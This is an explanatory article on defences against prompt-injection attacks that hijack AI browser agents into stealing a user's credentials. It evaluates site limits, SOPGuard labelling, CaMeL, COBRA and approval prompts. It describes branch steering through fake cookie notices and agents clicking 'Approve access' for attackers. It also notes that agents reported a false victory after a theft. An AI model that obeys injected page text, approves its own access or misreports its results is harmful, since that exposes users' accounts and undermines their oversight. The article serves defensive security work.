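The BioShocking theft was a chain of four links. The agent read a hostile page, opened a site where the user was logged in, read a secret there and sent it to the attacker. Cutting any one of these links stops the theft. Keeping the agent away from hostile text is the hardest, because an attacker can put it in a comment, an advertisement or an email as easily as on a page of their own. The defences below therefore mostly cut one of the later links. (An agent that deletes the user's mail does harm without sending anything out, so a defence against theft may not help there.)

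### Browsing without the user's logins

Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent its own browser, with none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. A hostile page can still send the agent to the user's bank or mailbox, but the agent won't be logged in there. The separation also stops an attacker from secretly signing the user in to the attacker's account, because cookies set in the agent's browser don't reach the user's.

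ChatGPT Atlas let users run its agent logged out. Chrome users can get much the same effect with a separate profile, which has its own cookies and extensions.

Keeping the agent out of logged-in accounts depends less on anyone's judgement than the other defences in this section, but it also gives up the most functionality, since the agent can't sort an inbox or reorder groceries. Trail of Bits concedes that this removes much of what makes AI browsers attractive, and suggests asking the user to sign in again, inside the agent's browser, when a task needs an account. OpenAI's cloud browser works roughly this way, so its protection weakens if the user never signs out.

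### Limiting a task to certain sites

Google aims to keep the user's logins available to Chrome's agent while limiting where the agent can use them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described this design in December 2025. Google launched auto browse, the feature the design was meant to protect, on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026).

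For each task, Chrome's design keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could go on the first list and the grocery shop on the second. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including frames from unrelated sites. A hijacked agent then can't read the user's mail during a shopping task, and it can send what it has read only to sites on the second list.

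Chrome also restricts the web addresses that the model generates to known, public ones. This blocks the route that Zenity Labs used to get a password out of a 1Password vault.

To decide which sites belong to a task, Google uses a variant of its User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or vetoes the agent's proposed actions. The variant checks new sites that the agent tries to open or that a page tries to redirect it to. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no raw text from the page, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly.

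Keeping page text away from the critic may also hide useful evidence. If the critic is told only that the agent proposes to type an answer into a puzzle, it cannot detect that the answer is somebody's login. The critic is also a model, so it can misjudge which sites a task needs. Parker gives no error rate for the critic.

The first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. This fits tests that winter by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in which Gemini in Chrome read other sites' pages embedded in frames. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) wrote in August that Chrome limits the agent to sites strictly relevant to the immediate task, but didn't say whether it now keeps a separate list of sites the agent may read.

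Site limits can't help when the secret and the attacker are on the same permitted site, as in the Instagram attack. They also suit a grocery order, which needs two or three sites, better than a week of research on a medical condition, for which the user can't list the necessary sites beforehand.

### Passwords the model never sees

Chrome's agent can sign in to a site through Google Password Manager without the model having direct access to the stored password. Claude's extension can do something similar with 1Password. This protects a password only while it stays inside the password manager. The credentials in the BioShocking test were text in a file on GitHub, which a password manager can't hide from the agent. It also can't hide a one-time code in an email or an API key that someone pasted into a shared document.

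According to Parker, Chrome's agent must get the user's approval before the password manager signs it in. If the user has signed out of an account, a hijacked agent therefore can't use the password manager to get back in unless the user agrees.

### Labels that follow the data

Wang and colleagues, who measured leaks between sites with SOPBench, also built a defence called SOPGuard and added it to the browser BrowserOS. SOPGuard lets the agent read freely, but it records where each piece of text came from and intervenes before the agent writes that text on another site.

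When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard saves the text in a database and labels it with the page's origin, as the same-origin policy defines it.

Agents often change text before they use it, so the labels have to carry over to the new text. For example, an agent might read a price at each of two shops and work out the average, which appears on neither page. SOPGuard prompts the model to list the saved items it used, then gives the average the labels of both shops. A cruder system could label everything the agent writes with every site it has visited, but then filling in almost any form would set off a warning.

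When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard looks up the labels of the text and compares them with the origin of the page. It stops the agent if:

some origin in labels(text) ≠ origin(page)

The user then gets a pop-up that names the sites involved, with buttons to approve or deny. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

On SOPBench, this reduced the violation rate to 0.00, both in the attacks and in the tests where data had leaked without an attacker. BrowserOS completed ordinary tasks about as well as before but took 2.07% to 5.79% longer.

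That score is zero partly because Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, even if the transfer is a theft. The result is good evidence that SOPGuard detected the transfers in the benchmark, but how many thefts it would prevent depends on how people answer the pop-up.

SOPGuard also relies on the model to label text by its source. Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with human-assigned ones, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 with up to ten sites involved, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse. A missed label could allow a theft, and a wrong one could interrupt the user unnecessarily. Labeling also requires extra calls to the model, which cost money.

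An attacker can target the tracing by planting text meant to persuade the model that the secret came from the attacker's own page. When the researchers tried this, handwritten versions barely changed the violation rate. Versions that a second model had repeatedly rewritten raised it slightly, after many more attempts. The attack is probably difficult because it has to fool the model twice, into stealing the data and into mislabelling where it came from. The researchers accept that someone may find a stronger version.

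As described, SOPGuard runs its check when the agent uses a tool that writes text into a page, so it might miss a secret that the agent leaks by opening a web address containing it.

Trail of Bits proposes a blunter rule that also covers addresses and doesn't require a model to trace anything. The browser lists every site whose content has entered the conversation. The agent may contact any site while the list is empty, only the listed site when there is one, and no sites when there are several. The rule is easy to enforce, but it would prevent an agent from comparing prices at two shops, because it couldn't open the second shop's page after reading the first's.

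### Planning before reading

Another approach sets the agent's steps before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. The best-known example is CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025. It divides the work between two models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The reader processes emails, documents and web pages, but it has no tools and can't change the program. Ordinary software runs the program.

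Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a document and send him some notes. The planner writes a two-step program that gets the address from the document and sends the notes to it. If the document also contains an order to send the user's whole mailbox to a stranger, the agent doesn't follow it, because the program has no step for that.

The document could still give a false address for Bob. To deal with this, CaMeL records where every value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against rules a programmer has written, and allows or denies the call. A rule might forbid sending private notes to an address that came from an untrusted document. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with tools such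 as email and calendars, and completed a comparable share of tasks.

This design suits web browsing much less well. Unlike a call to an email tool, a click can do almost anything, and a planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for every menu, notice and error that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for plans in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

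Some tasks are impossible under this design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's latest email requests, the planner can't work out the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, argues that the loss of performance on other tasks is likely to shrink as models get better at planning.

Attackers can also get around a fixed plan. Any sensible plan for the web includes a branch for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The fake notice sent the program down a branch it already contained, without the attacker adding any instructions. The paper calls this branch steering.

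*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a remedy called COBRA. For each branch of the plan, COBRA's planner lists the sites the agent may contact and, where a description of the site is available, the operations it may perform. Software between the browser and the internet blocks any request outside those limits. On the paper's own benchmark of 101 tasks, branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against one with a separate planner and reader, and never against COBRA.

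COBRA completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the design with a separate planner and reader, which already completed fewer than an ordinary agent. An attacker can also still spoil a task without stealing anything. On four other benchmarks, COBRA blocked all 1,259 attacks of the kinds it was designed for, but finished only 79% of the user's tasks while under attack.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an October 2025 guideline for people who design agents, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it processes untrusted content, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three should have human supervision or some other reliable check.

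The three properties cover all four links of the theft, because access to private data includes both the logged-in site and the secret on it. Removing any one of them prevents the agent from doing different tasks. An agent with no access to private data can research a purchase but can't check the user's order history. An agent that can't act or communicate can summarise the inbox but can't reply to anyone. An agent that isn't exposed to untrusted content can tidy up the user's own files but has to stay off most of the web.

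An AI browser running in the user's normal profile has all three properties from the start. The rule would therefore require supervision for almost everything people want the browser to do, which in practice means relying on confirmation prompts again.

### The puzzle attack, defence by defence

Nobody appears to have published a test of the BioShocking page against any of these defences, so the outcomes below are inferences from their designs. The user asks the agent to win the game, the game sends it to an address that redirects to GitHub, and to answer the last question the agent must give the text it found there.

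| Defence | Where the puzzle attack should stop | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the user's logins | At GitHub, which returns a login page instead of a private file | The user not having signed in to GitHub in the agent's browser |
| Chrome's site limits | At the redirect, which the critic has to approve | The critic seeing that a puzzle doesn't need GitHub |
| Password tool | It doesn't stop, because the credentials are text on a page | – |
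| SOPGuard | Just before the agent types the credentials into the puzzle | Correct labels and the user clicking "deny" |
| Rule from Trail of Bits | At the redirect, because the agent has already read the puzzle site | The browser checking redirects as well as ordinary links |
| CaMeL | At the latest when the agent tries to submit the text, if a rule protects private files | Somebody having written that rule |
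| COBRA | At the redirect, because GitHub isn't on the list of permitted sites | The planner not having included GitHub |
| Rule of Two | Before the game starts, because the agent should play it logged out | The user or the vendor following the rule |

The redirect fooled the agents, but software that checks the address of the page that finally loads should still identify the right site. SOPGuard labels text with the origin of the page the agent is on when it reads the text, so it would label the credentials as coming from GitHub even though the puzzle had called the address "/code".

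CaMeL's planner has to plan the game without seeing it, which causes trouble even before any theft begins. It could write a loop that reads each question, gets an answer from the reader and types it in. The loop would get past 2 + 2 because it could try again after a wrong answer. But it would fail at the instruction to open another page, and lose the game, unless the planner had included a branch for following the puzzle's links. With that branch, the redirect becomes a case of branch steering, which the plan alone doesn't stop, so the user would also need limits like COBRA's.

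Chrome's other confirmation prompts might not appear. Parker lists visits to banking and medical sites, sign-ins, purchases and messages among the steps that trigger them. Opening a code repository where the user is already signed in isn't on that list, and submitting a puzzle answer may not look consequential.

### Would one question break the chain?

LayerX writes that a simple question, "I'm about to copy data from your GitHub repository. Continue?", "would break the chain", but it didn't test the question on users. SOPGuard and, in many cases, the Rule of Two also end by asking the user a similar question, so these defenses depend a good deal on whether people read such prompts before they answer.

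People who keep having to click "approve" often stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

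Anthropic had a reason to make manual approval look bad, because it published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Commands are also harder to understand than a sentence about GitHub. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid constant prompts.

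Describing an agent's actions in plain language seems to help users supervise it, but not enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant attempted went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action, each described in ordinary words, still allowed 40% of those seven. About a third let the assistant read private messages unrelated to the task.

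Setting rules in advance did worse. Another group in the same study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, apparently because many wanted to keep control of each decision, but then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

A game could make it harder for users to tell whether an agent needs the data it asks to share. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant should share with various tools, and sometimes included data that the task didn't need. Participants refused to share data about 62% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, and shared it about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary. A puzzle that can't be won without a certain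 "code" makes the code look necessary. But people were more careful with very sensitive items, and withheld their social security number in 46% of cases even when the task required it. A permission prompt that said "login credentials" might therefore work better than one that said "data".

None of these studies involved a real attack on a real account, and people may be more careful with their own accounts. LayerX's question would also surprise users, since someone who asked for a puzzle has no reason to expect GitHub to come up. It would probably stop a good share of thefts. But if 10,000 hijacked agents reached the question, about 4,000 thefts would go ahead if users approved as often as those in Yan's first group, and about 8,600 if they approved as often as Anthropic's testers.

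LayerX wants the agent to ask the user before it reads anything in a logged-in account. An agent sorting an inbox would have to ask at every step, and users would soon learn to approve requests without checking them. SOPGuard prompts the user only when text is about to move from one site to another, which happens less often and is closer to the harm.

Attackers can also deliberately wear users down with approval requests. A game could trigger a dozen harmless requests before a harmful one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes a simulation in which reviewer fatigue and a flood of approval requests together raised the average harm from 0.11 to 0.39 on a ten-point scale, although the simulation used assumptions about how tired reviewers behave.

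Another option is for the browser to ask the user once, at the start, which accounts the task may use. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they at least seem to read them.

The agent must not be able to answer a request for approval itself, wherever the request appears. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, gave agents tasks such as summarising a page on which an attacker had left a two-sentence note saying that work was blocked until someone cleared an access review. The agents opened the review page and pressed "Approve access", which gave an outsider access to the user's account or, in other runs, registered an address to receive the account's billing events. Without a defence, this happened in all 73 attack runs. When one of the models was told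 that only the user could authorise such a step, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded.

Many websites use a button like that to check that a person has agreed. A confirmation prompt for an agent therefore has to appear in the browser's own window, where the agent can't click. Hossen also tested a check on the website's side that compared each request with a list of what the user had authorised before the agent started. It rejected all 70 attempts and allowed every approval the user had asked for. To do the same, ordinary websites would need a way to receive that list from the browser.

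### What users and employers can do now

Users have the most control before the agent starts. LayerX advises them to decide what the agent should be able to see and to revoke its access afterwards. They can do this by giving the agent a separate browser or profile, signing in there only to the accounts a task needs, and signing out when the task is finished. The agent rarely needs any account for games, quizzes and unfamiliar websites.

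Users should keep passwords in a password manager, not in the chat, an email or a document, where an agent could read them as ordinary text. When a confirmation prompt appears, the user should check whether the site it names is related to the request. If the prompt names GitHub during a puzzle, for example, the user should refuse and stop the task. The agent's closing message isn't reliable evidence of what happened, since the agents in the BioShocking test reported a victory. Chrome logs each step, and the user can read the log while the agent works. Anyone who finds that a login has leaked should change it and sign out of all sessions, because deleting the conversation doesn't undo the leak.

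Companies can remove some of the secrets from the files an agent can read. The file in the test contained working credentials in plain text, which is bad practice even without AI browsers. A company can scan its repositories for such files, replace any credentials it finds and switch to ones that expire quickly. It can also give an agent its own account with access to only a few projects, so that a hijacked agent can't open everything its user can.

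Some browsers now let companies control agents centrally. Berschadski describes a paid version of Chrome for companies that applies an employee's access rules to the employee's agent and inspects the data that agents move. The access rules alone wouldn't have stopped the BioShocking theft, because the victim was allowed to read the repository. Inspecting the data might have stopped it, if the software recognised a credential being sent to an unapproved site, but Berschadski reports no tests of this. The browsing history in Chrome also marks which pages the agent opened, which would help a company work out afterwards what an attacker got.

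A company can also decide which AI browsers may access work accounts. According to LayerX, the makers of Fellou, Genspark Browser and Sigma Browser never answered its report. Employers have good reason to keep those browsers' agents out of company systems unless the vendors can show they have dealt with the problem.
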